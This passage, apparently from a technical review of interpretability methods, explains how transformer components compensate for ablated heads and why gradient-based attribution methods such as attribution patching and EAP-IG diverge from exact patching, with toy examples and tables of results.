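### Release of suppression

Compensation can come from a component that normally works against the removed one. Suppose an early head adds $x$ to the correct token's logit and a later component subtracts $0.7x$ in response. Their net contribution is $0.3x$. If we remove the head, the later component no longer subtracts $0.7x$, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$, and the other $0.7x$ counts as self-repair.

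Rushing and Nanda found individual neurons that compensate for an ablated attention head. When they ablated a head just before the last MLP layer of Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and it lowered it less after the ablation. In Llama-7B, the top neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons that compensated varied from prompt to prompt, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of the tokens studied.

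Attention heads can do the same. A copy-suppression head attends to a word that the network is about to predict and lowers that word's logit. If the name movers no longer promote "Mary", the head lowers the logit for "Mary" by less.

### Backup heads

A backup head may contribute little until the main heads are removed. Rushing and Nanda suggest how this could work without a dedicated repair mechanism. Earlier components might write a signal that a name needs copying, and the first head able to copy the name would do so and mark the task as done. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is still in the residual stream when a later head reads it. As evidence, they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began copying names.

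Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used IOI prompts to test whether backup heads react directly to the missing output of "retrieval heads", which play the same role as name movers. They hid this output from the backup heads alone, rather than removing the retrieval heads completely. The backup heads barely responded, or responded slightly in the wrong direction. Copy-suppression heads, by contrast, suppressed less when the same output was missing from their input.

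If a backup head directly read a "done" signal from the heads it replaces, hiding their output from it should have triggered it. The signal may instead pass through other components, which still received the retrieval heads' output in this experiment.

### Normalisation

Compensation can occur even when no later head or neuron changes its output. The final normalisation step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length, so removing one contribution rescales all the others.

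Suppose the stream is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the first coordinate determines the right token's logit. After we divide by the length, that coordinate is 0.6. Now remove a head that wrote $(2, 0)$. The stream becomes $(1, 4)$, with length $\sqrt{17} \approx 4.12$, and the first coordinate becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{17}} \approx 0.243.$$

If we had frozen the divisor at 5, the result would have been 0.2, a loss of 0.4. The actual loss is about 0.357, so normalisation offsets about 11% of the 0.4.

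Rushing and Nanda give the general formula. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

When the stream gets shorter, $S/S'$ is greater than 1 and the first term scales up the logit produced by the rest of the network. The outputs of heads that promote the right token tend to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing them usually shortens it. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it mattered most, the divisor fell in 91% of cases under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and all cases under zero ablation.

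Normalisation can also make damage worse. If the removed head had written $(1, -3)$ into the same stream, removing it would leave $(2, 7)$. That vector is longer than the original, so the normalised first coordinate would fall to 0.275, whereas a frozen divisor would give 0.4.

How much normalisation matters depends on the experiment. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and measured on the 2% of tokens where the head contributes most. They limit each token's value to between 0% and 100% before averaging, because many of the ratios are extreme, and they treat the result as rough. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity.

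Gupta and colleagues found that normalisation played a smaller role in GPT-2 XL, supplying about 0.14 of the 0.97 logits of repair after they removed ten retrieval heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, by Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), reports a share of no more than 4.5% in four larger models. Their intervention replaced a neuron's value with one from a matching prompt, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream as deletion does.

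Attention is also normalised, since a head's weights over earlier positions must sum to 1. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that carry the same information. If we block one, the other receives all the weight and the head's output doesn't change. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports self-repair between attention scores, the numbers from which these weights are computed, in Gemma-2, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

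### Compensation in larger models

Gupta and colleagues divided compensation into exact shares, which makes it possible to compare models of different sizes. Let $D$ be the direct contribution that the ablation removes. Let $R$ be the suppression released, $B$ the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ the effect of normalisation. The drop in the logit difference is then

$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

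They removed retrieval heads from six Pythia models, adjusting the damage so that $D$ was about 0.8 logits in each, and averaged over 2,000 IOI prompts. In a second version, they froze the copy-suppression heads and the main backup heads at their normal outputs.

| Parameters | Removed ($D$) | Suppression released ($R$) | Other heads and MLPs ($B$) | Normalisation ($N$) | Remaining drop ($H$) | Drop with responding heads frozen |
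|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | 0.583 | 0.161 | 0.120 | −0.067 | 0.728 |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.045 | 1.021 | 0.045 | −0.226 | 0.815 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | 0.003 | 0.752 | 0.028 | −0.027 | 0.464 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.167 | 0.180 | 0.065 | 0.476 | 1.770 |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.009 | 0.561 | 0.905 |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.076 | 0.144 | 0.049 | 0.581 | 1.018 |

The three smaller models compensated for slightly more than the entire loss, so removing heads that help with the task improved their scores. The 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about a third of the loss. A researcher who relied on total effects would conclude that these heads matter in the larger models and not in the smaller ones, although the heads' direct contribution was about the same in all six models.

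The smaller models also compensated in different ways. In the 410-million-parameter model, most of the repair came from released suppression, while in the 1-billion-parameter model nearly all of it came from other heads, mainly a single one.

This is weaker evidence for a steady trend with size than it may appear, because there is only one trained network at each size and one task, and most of the change happens between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. McGrath and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model restored about 70% of the loss in its middle layers, though on a different task and with whole layers removed. Gupta and colleagues also counted only two copy-suppression heads in each model, so any suppression by other heads would appear in the $B$ column.

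A network can also compensate for components that are damaged but not deleted. When Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to store the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at low precision, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. With a better rounding method, the share of such damage that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest. They warn that compression that looks harmless in a small model may therefore be harmful in a large one.

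### Sudden or gradual response

Removing a component completely can't show whether its backup switches on suddenly or responds in proportion to the damage. In the toy network, the proportional rule $b = 1 - a$ and a switch that sets $b$ to 1 only when $a$ reaches 0 give the same result if we remove $a$. If we halve $a$, the proportional rule gives $b = 0.5$ and keeps the output at 1, while the switch leaves $b$ at 0 and the output falls to 0.5.

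Ahmad and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had to judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the model's preference for the right verdict. The researchers moved these neurons by steps from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the verdict. (Most of the units they describe are single neurons.)

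They write the strength of the original signal as $\lambda$, which is 1 normally, 0 at the midpoint between the two statements and −1 after a full swap. A unit's contribution closely followed a straight line,

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. It was negative for 52 of those, so these units supported the verdict more as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of the unit's range. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten testable heads fitted such a line, all with negative slopes.

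Ahmad and colleagues conclude that "repair" is only the release of an existing opposition. Their measurements support a gradual response over a sudden one, at least for units selected because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. But a fixed linear relationship doesn't imply opposition in the intact network. In the toy network, $b = 1 - a$ is exactly linear, but $b$ contributes nothing until we weaken $a$. Whether a backup was opposing the main component or idle depends on its contribution in the intact run, which the slope alone doesn't determine.

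Some layers partly oppose each other even without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven model families, a layer's contribution pointed partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated).

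When they then scaled the previous layer's contribution between zero and twice its normal size, the opposition grew roughly in line with it. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer often wrote partly in the missing direction, especially early in the network, as it would if it were compensating. But GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern between neighbouring layers, so the pattern can't explain GPT-2 small's backup heads.

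### Preventing compensation

The simplest remedy is to measure the direct effect instead, by freezing every later component. But this blocks the indirect routes through which many components normally affect the output. The S-inhibition heads, for example, would appear to have almost no effect, because they act by steering the name movers. Freezing also puts the network in an inconsistent state, since later components behave as if the removed one were still there.

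Experimenters can freeze less of the network. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing only the normalisation divisor, or avoiding zero ablation, which changes the length of the residual stream the most. Gupta and colleagues froze only the heads that respond to the ablation. In the 12-billion-parameter model, freezing 34 backup heads raised the drop from 0.58 to 0.88 logits, although the net response of all the attention heads they counted as backups was only 0.07. The backups were therefore compensating for the ablation, but other changes partly cancelled their effect.

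Freezing the copy-suppression heads as well raised the drop to 1.02, more than the 0.85 that the ablation removed directly. Losing the retrieval heads evidently disrupted other components too, and compensation had hidden that damage. This method requires first finding the responding heads. Gupta and colleagues chose them on 1,000 prompts and tested them on new ones, but this would miss heads that respond only on other kinds of text.

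Another remedy is to remove the suspected backups together with the main component. This tests whether they are jointly necessary and still lets later components respond, but a further backup may respond to the larger removal. The number of possible sets also grows quickly with set size. GPT-2 small's heads form 10,296 pairs but about 481 million sets of five. Averaging over random subsets avoids testing every set, but it gives a different kind of result.

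### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues devised two tests for whether a circuit includes the backups it should. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when circuit $C$ runs with everything else ablated, and let $M$ be the whole model. The circuit is complete if

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every set $K$ of the circuit's own components. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage.

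For example, in the either-suffices network, the circuit containing only $a$ matches the whole network, since both output 1. If we remove $a$ from both, the circuit outputs 0 but the network still outputs 1, which shows that the circuit is missing $b$.

GPT-2 small gave a similar result. A simpler IOI circuit without the backup heads or the heads that oppose the right name came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, while the full 26-head circuit missed by 0.46. The simpler circuit was therefore more faithful, but it was less complete. When the researchers knocked out classes of heads such as the name movers, it did much worse than the model, because the model still had its backup heads.

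A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the full circuit passed both tests. They then built sets one head at a time, always adding the head that made the mismatch largest. This greedy search found sets with a mismatch of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes in unexplained combinations. The circuit was therefore missing something important that a search limited to sensible-looking sets would not have shown.

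Completeness alone would allow a circuit to include the whole network, so the minimality test asks whether each component $v$ belongs. It requires some set $K$ of other components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. This is close to contextual necessity, except that everything outside the circuit is already ablated and the behaviour need not survive the loss of $K$. Redundant components can pass. In the either-suffices network, $a$ makes no difference while $b$ is present, but it passes when $K = \{b\}$.

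Every head in the IOI circuit passed, although some had an effect of only about 1% of the model's logit difference. The researchers usually took $K$ to be the other heads of the same class and chose it more carefully where that failed. Because they had so much freedom to choose $K$, an effect that small is weak evidence that a head matters in the intact model.

### Whole circuits in weight-sparse transformers

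Removing an entire circuit at once avoids the search through subsets, but it is informative only if the circuit is small, because removing a large one could break almost anything. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, trained models on Python code while forcing most weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The sparse models' circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same training loss.

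The researchers used 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the fewest nodes that could keep the loss down to 0.15 while every other node stayed at its average activation. (A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.) The search therefore selected for sufficiency. The researchers also fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits of each pruned model, which helped the circuits reach the target loss.

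To test necessity, they instead ablated the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model running. The model became much worse at the task. This is the completeness test with $K$ equal to the whole circuit. If the model had contained a second circuit able to take over the task, it should have kept performing well. The result shows that the circuit's nodes are jointly necessary, but not that every node matters or that the circuit responds correctly to smaller amounts of damage.

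One of the circuits shows how ambiguous "redundant" can be. The model tracks nesting depth to decide how many brackets close a nested list, and two attention layers write almost the same depth signal to the same channel. Deleting the later layer's signal raised the model's loss on its training data by 0.004 per token, but replacing it with a rescaled copy of the earlier layer's signal raised the loss by only 0.0007.

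The later layer therefore adds little information, but the model uses it to amplify the signal. The researchers left the layer out of their description of the circuit and strengthened the earlier signal to compensate. They warn that such rescaling, used freely, can hide other computations that share the same channel.

Later work on these models, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), measures the effect of ablating a single weight across many texts and scores an explanation of the weight by how much of that effect the explanation accounts for. If another weight compensated fully, there would be no effect to explain, even if the model constantly used the ablated weight.

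### Is compensation a function of the intact network?

McGrath and colleagues point out that the ability to survive losing a layer seems to waste parameters, because the model never loses one in normal use. They suggest that it may help during training, because a network with backups would lose less performance if an update occasionally damaged a component. They stress that this is conjecture.

Compensation may also be a side effect of mechanisms with other purposes. This is clearly true of normalisation, which is part of the architecture and responds to any change in the length of the residual stream vector. It may also be true of suppression. Wang and colleagues speculate that heads that lower the correct name's logit keep the model from making confident errors.

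Gupta and colleagues found some support for such a purpose. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name rises above its final value partway through the network and then falls, so suppression may be correcting an overshoot. The two largest models show no overshoot on average and have less suppression to release. However, the overshoot disappeared when the researchers compared the right name with the rest of the vocabulary instead of with the other name.

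Rushing and Nanda discuss a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer reduces the remaining error in the residual stream's current estimate of the answer. Later layers would then also correct errors that an experimenter introduced. They found some support for this in heads whose direct effect shrinks when the head's own output is added to its input, as would be expected if less error remained to correct. But they also have the impression that induction heads and previous-token heads are not repaired, and some circuits seem too complex for several layers to repeat.

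Ordinary text, with no intervention, can help decide between these possibilities. If a backup responds to the main head in normal use, it should be more active on prompts where the main head happens to be weak. The nearest evidence comes from Patrawala and colleagues, who found that neighbouring layers oppose each other in ordinary runs. Training produces this opposition, which in one model, OLMo 7B, was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. But the layers replaced a contribution only when the researchers had removed or greatly reduced it, and they caution that such states don't occur in normal use.

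A stronger test would break the link between the two components by giving the backup the main head's output from a different prompt while the rest of the network runs normally. If this makes predictions on ordinary text worse, the link is useful there, but if predictions get worse only in an ablated network, the compensation is probably incidental. Gupta and colleagues' experiment suggests that the link may run through several other components, in which case the test would have to break those routes as well.

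Training experiments could show where compensation comes from. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of head 9.9, a name mover, grew steadily as researchers fine-tuned the model on IOI, until its behaviour changed abruptly. This result shows that training can strengthen compensation, but it covers only one head and doesn't show what the training rewarded. Comparing networks trained identically except for dropout would at least measure how much of the compensation dropout causes.

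## Partial scaling and gradient attribution

Full ablation, partial scaling and gradient attribution measure different parts of the same curve, which plots the model's output against the scale of a component's activation. They can disagree when that curve isn't a straight line.

### The response curve

Suppose we multiply a component's activation by a factor $m$ and let everything after it recompute. Let $F(m)$ be the resulting output measure. The intact network gives $F(1)$ and zero ablation gives $F(0)$, so the effect of full ablation is $F(1) - F(0)$. Partial scaling samples the curve between those ends, and the gradient gives its slope at the intact end, $F'(1)$. Adding up the slopes along the whole curve recovers the full effect:

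$$F(1) - F(0) = \int_0^1 F'(m)\,dm.$$

We can define the same kind of curve for any other replacement value. If $c$ is the normal activation and $c'$ its replacement, we set the activation to $c' + m(c - c')$, so $m = 0$ means complete replacement.

Here are five simple curves, each with an intact output of 1:

| Curve | $F(m)$ | Drop at $m = 0.5$ | Drop at $m = 0$ | Slope at $m = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
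| Linear | $m$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Saturated | $\min(1,\ 2m)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold | $\max(0,\ 2m - 1)$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Valley | $\lvert 2m - 1 \rvert$ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Hump | $\min(3m,\ 2 - m)$ | −0.5 | 1 | −1 |

In the saturated case, the component supplies twice as much as the output can use, so halving it doesn't reduce the output. In the threshold case, the output needs more than half of the normal contribution, so halving the component is as bad as removing it. The last two curves, the valley and the hump, are non-monotonic. In the valley, removing the component looks harmless, but halving it takes the output to 0. In the hump, halving the component raises the output and the slope has the wrong sign, even though removing the component eliminates the output.

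A small drop at $m = 0.5$ therefore doesn't show that the drop at $m = 0$ is small. If the output never rises as we weaken the component, the drop at $m = 0$ is at least as large as the drop at $m = 0.5$. We get an upper limit if each equal reduction in $m$ does no more damage than the one before, in which case the drop at $m = 0$ is at most twice the drop at $m = 0.5$. The saturated curve doesn't meet this condition, because all of its damage comes in the second half of the reduction.

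A limit on how sharply the curve bends would also help. If $|F''|$ never exceeds $K$, doubling the drop at $m = 0.5$ gives the full effect to within $K/4$, while the slope at $m = 1$ gives it to within $K/2$. One extra run at half strength therefore halves the worst-case error. But nobody knows $K$ in advance for a real network, and the curve bends a little even for a component that writes straight to the logits, because scaling its output also changes the normalisation divisor.

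### The toy networks

On inputs that show the behaviour, with zero as the replacement value, the two toy networks have these curves:

| | Either-suffices | Both-needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output when we scale $a$ alone | 1 at every $m$ | $m$ |
| Output when we scale both | $\min(1,\ 2m)$ | $\max(0,\ 2m - 1)$ |
| Slope with respect to $a$ in the intact network | 0 | 1 |
| The slopes for $a$ and $b$ added together | 0 | 2 |
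| Integrated gradient of $a$ along the joint path | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the either-suffices network, weakening $a$ alone never affects the output. Weakening both components has no effect until $m$ falls below 0.5, after which the output declines to 0.

Gradient attribution usually multiplies a component's activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. Since both activations are 1, each component's score equals its slope. The two scores add up to 0 in the either-suffices network and 2 in the both-needed network, though both networks output 1.

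For a single component, the gradient matches full ablation exactly in both networks, so approximation error does not explain these totals. A more accurate estimate of single ablations would still miss the redundancy.

Integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, guarantees that the scores add up to the total change in the output. It moves the network from a baseline state to its actual state, averages each component's slope along the way, and multiplies that average by the change in the component's activation. On the joint path, $a$ and $b$ rise together from 0 to 1. In the either-suffices network, the slope with respect to $a$ is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second, so

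$$\int_0^{0.5} 1\,dm + \int_{0.5}^{1} 0\,dm = 0.5.$$

In the both-needed network, the slope is 0 in the first half of the path and 1 in the second, so the average is also 0.5. Each component gets half the credit in either network, so the method can't distinguish the two networks. The order of the slopes differs between them, but averaging discards it.

The integrated gradient also depends on the path. If only $a$ changes and $b$ stays at 1, the integrated gradient of $a$ is 0 in the either-suffices network and 1 in the both-needed network, the same values as full ablation gives. Two results labeled "integrated gradients" may therefore measure different things.

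### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, uses the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with one from another input. The estimate is

$$\hat\Delta = (c' - c)\cdot \nabla_c Y,$$

where $\nabla_c Y$ is the gradient of the output measure with respect to the component's activation in the intact run. This is $-F'(1)$, with the minus sign because the estimate is of a change away from the intact state.

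Gradient attribution needs only three passes through the network to cover every component. Forward passes on the original and alternative prompts provide every $c$ and $c'$, and one backward pass, the calculation that also computes gradients during training, provides every gradient. Exact patching needs a separate forward pass for each component. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, counted 2.7 billion candidate components in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each MLP neuron at each position as separate.

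The estimate can depend on details that don't affect real patching, such as whether it uses a neuron's input or its output. Take a neuron that computes $\max(0,\ x)$, with $x = -1$ on the original prompt and $x = 2$ on the other. Replacing $x$ changes the neuron's output from 0 to 2, which has the same effect as replacing the output directly. But at $x = -1$ the slope with respect to $x$ is 0, so an estimate based on $x$ is also 0. An estimate based on the output avoids this problem, which is why Kramár and colleagues measured neurons after the nonlinear function.

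Gradient attribution in the intact run doesn't work with some output measures. For example, the KL divergence from the intact network is at its minimum of 0 in that run, so its gradient is 0 and every component gets a score of 0.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues wanted to screen components with attribution patching, then test the highest-scoring ones with exact patching. Exact patching would reveal any component that had scored too high, but one that scored too low might never be tested. They found two common causes of these underestimates.

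The first is saturated attention. A head scores each available position by comparing the query vector at the current position with that position's key vector, then turns the scores into weights with a softmax. When one position already has nearly all the weight, a small change in its score hardly alters the weights, but a large change may alter them substantially.

Suppose changing one key changes its score, relative to the others, from 6 to −6. The softmax then reduces to

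$$w(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}},$$

so the weight on that position falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025. The slope at $s = 6$ is only about 0.0025, and multiplying it by the change of −12 predicts a fall of 0.03. The real fall is 0.995, over 30 times as large.

The remedy is to calculate this step exactly. Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights with the new query or key, and use the gradient only for what happens afterwards:

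$$\hat\Delta = (w' - w)\cdot \nabla_w Y.$$

For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its effects through later layers. Suppose a component has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true value. Components that later layers partly compensate for are especially prone to this error, since compensation is an indirect effect that opposes the direct one.

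To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. They call this GradDrop. With $L$ layers, the score is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat\Delta_\ell\big|,$$

where $\hat\Delta_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. They divide by $L - 1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives 0.

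Suppose the network in the example has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 22 gives 0.01. The score is $1.22/23 \approx 0.053$, about half the true effect but five times the plain estimate. The score is useful for deciding what to test but is not an effect size. A component whose effects cancel completely would still get a positive score, although ablating it does nothing.

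Attribution patching with both changes is called AtP\*. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. When the 12-billion-parameter model had to name Barcelona's country, many of the attention components that plain attribution patching missed were queries and keys whose replacement substantially changed the attention weights. Recomputing the attention weights fixed most of these misses.

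The evidence that cancellation caused the misses is more mixed. For the three worst misses that GradDrop corrected, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect. The first two fit the explanation, but the third neuron had no direct effect to cancel. Its indirect effects might have cancelled one another instead. GradDrop also helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because these cancellations tended to depend on the prompt.

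They recommend gradient estimates mainly for small components such as neurons and heads, which tend to have straighter response curves than whole layers. They evaluated how well the methods ranked components, not how closely the estimates matched the true effects.

### Integrated gradients for connections

Circuit searches often score the connections between components instead of the components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same estimate to a connection from $u$ to $v$, using the change in $u$'s output and the gradient with respect to $v$'s input. Exact patching would need a separate forward pass for each connection. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of compute even in GPT-2 small.

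Like attribution patching, EAP is unreliable where the gradient is close to zero, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* notes. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, therefore combined EAP with integrated gradients. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the altered prompt, $x'$, with those of the original, $x$, in $n$ steps, and averages the gradient over the blends:

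$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u' - z_u)\cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - x')\right).$$

Here $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are $u$'s outputs on the two prompts and $L$ is the loss. Five steps were enough in practice. The method also works with KL divergence, because its gradient is generally nonzero on the blended inputs.

Blending the inputs changes every component at once, so EAP-IG follows a joint path. More steps make the average more precise, but it does not converge to the effect of ablating one connection. In the toy networks, it converges to 0.5 for each component, whereas the single-ablation effects are 0 and 1.

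With only five steps, even the joint-path value is rough. The formula samples the path at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In the either-suffices network the slope is 1 at the first two points, so the score is 0.4. In the both-needed network it is 1 at the other three, so the score is 0.6. The difference comes entirely from where the samples fall. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) samples the middle of each step instead, which takes no extra computation. When the curve is smooth, the error then shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$ instead of $1/n$. With four steps sampled this way, both toy scores are exactly 0.5.

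Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They used each set of scores to select circuits, then replaced everything outside each circuit with activations from the altered prompt. On verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections. The selected heads often had no inputs within the circuit, and pruning these heads left the circuits of 100 and 200 connections empty. The other methods avoided this partly because they gave a high score to the connection from the input embedding to the first MLP layer.

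On IOI, integration didn't help. Circuits based on exact patching quickly exceeded 80% of the model's performance, while those based on EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60%.

On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching, higher than EAP's. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and its ranking agreed better with exact patching only among roughly the top 50 connections. Over all connections, EAP's ranking agreed better. More accurate estimates of single ablations alone therefore can't explain why EAP-IG finds better circuits.

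### How far the estimates are from real effects

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors directly on 14 combinations of model and task. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest real effects, then divided it by the range of all real effects. For plain attribution patching, the result ranged from 7% for choosing a later year in Gemma-2-2B to 69% for recalling facts in Pythia-410M. Errors on IOI were between 15% and 22% in all five models tested.

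They also tried a correction based on curvature. In terms of the response curve, plain attribution patching estimates the full drop as $F'(1)$, and the correction changes this to

$$F'(1) - \tfrac12 F''(1).$$

This requires one more backward pass. For large changes, researchers can split the correction into several steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at each one.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With curvature, one step | With curvature, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
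|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-2 small, later year | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | too costly |

Integrated gradients here moves one head at a time along its own path, so the estimate should converge to the real effect as the number of steps grows. On facts in Pythia-410M, the error was still 64% after ten steps. Either the curves bend very sharply there, or the estimates and the measured effects differ for some reason other than curvature.

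The one-step correction made the estimate worse for IOI in Pythia-410M, because the change in activation was too large for the curvature at one end to describe the whole curve. The correction also can't account for a bend further along the curve. On the saturated curve, the slope and curvature are 0 at $m = 1$, so the corrected estimate is still 0.

Most of the curvature comes from the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream computation was 2 to 66 times that of the patched neuron's own nonlinear function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the neuron's curvature alone gave errors above 750%. The attention correction in AtP\* handles the first nonlinear step after a query or key, so it doesn't remove the error caused by the rest of the downstream computation.

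Zhang and Wang identify estimates that may be unreliable, without any real patching, by dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the plain estimate. In Pythia-410M, a ratio above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those were that far off.

Errors of this size often leave rankings largely unchanged. On IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching recovered 19 of the 20 heads with the largest real effects. But it can misrank important heads. Head 4.11 was seventh by real effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The curvature correction moved it up to twelfth.

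Attribution patching can also work well in one model and fail in a similar one. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and real effects in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in $\pi_{0.5}$. For changes to direction words in $\pi_{0.5}$, the method predicted the largest positive effect of any kind of change, but the real effect was negative.

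Random errors tend to cancel when averaged over many prompts, but the errors of attribution patching may not. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) found that the errors of different components on one prompt tend to have the same sign, and that a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt. In a small GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

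The same regularity makes them easier to correct. For a single prompt, Zhang and colleagues patched a small sample of components exactly and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error. They used the rest of their budget to patch the highest-scoring components exactly. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the whole budget on the highest-scoring components. For heads' average effects over many fact-recall prompts, corrections learned from separate prompts reduced the error by 75% to 79%, with no exact patching on the prompts under study.

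### Why worse estimates can produce better circuits

Gradient methods sometimes find better circuits than exact patching does on MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, so they are more than fast approximations of patching. MIB tests circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of a model's connections. One of its two main scores is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, so 0 is best. For a small transformer trained to contain a known IOI circuit, MIB instead reports the probability that a random connection in that circuit ranks above a random one outside it, so 1 is best.

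| How connections were scored | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

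Exact patching did best on GPT-2 small but far worse than every gradient method elsewhere, and on the known circuit it did worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues give two possible reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

The either-suffices network shows how the second reason could work. A search based on exact patching would discard both components, which is the mistake Mueller warned of. A search based on integrated gradients would keep both, because each scores 0.5. That score is a wrong estimate of the effect of removing $a$ alone, but it leads to a better circuit.

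This can't be the whole explanation, because plain EAP also beat exact patching on Qwen, even though it too gives both components a score of 0. A method that learned which connections to keep by masking many at once didn't perform best either.

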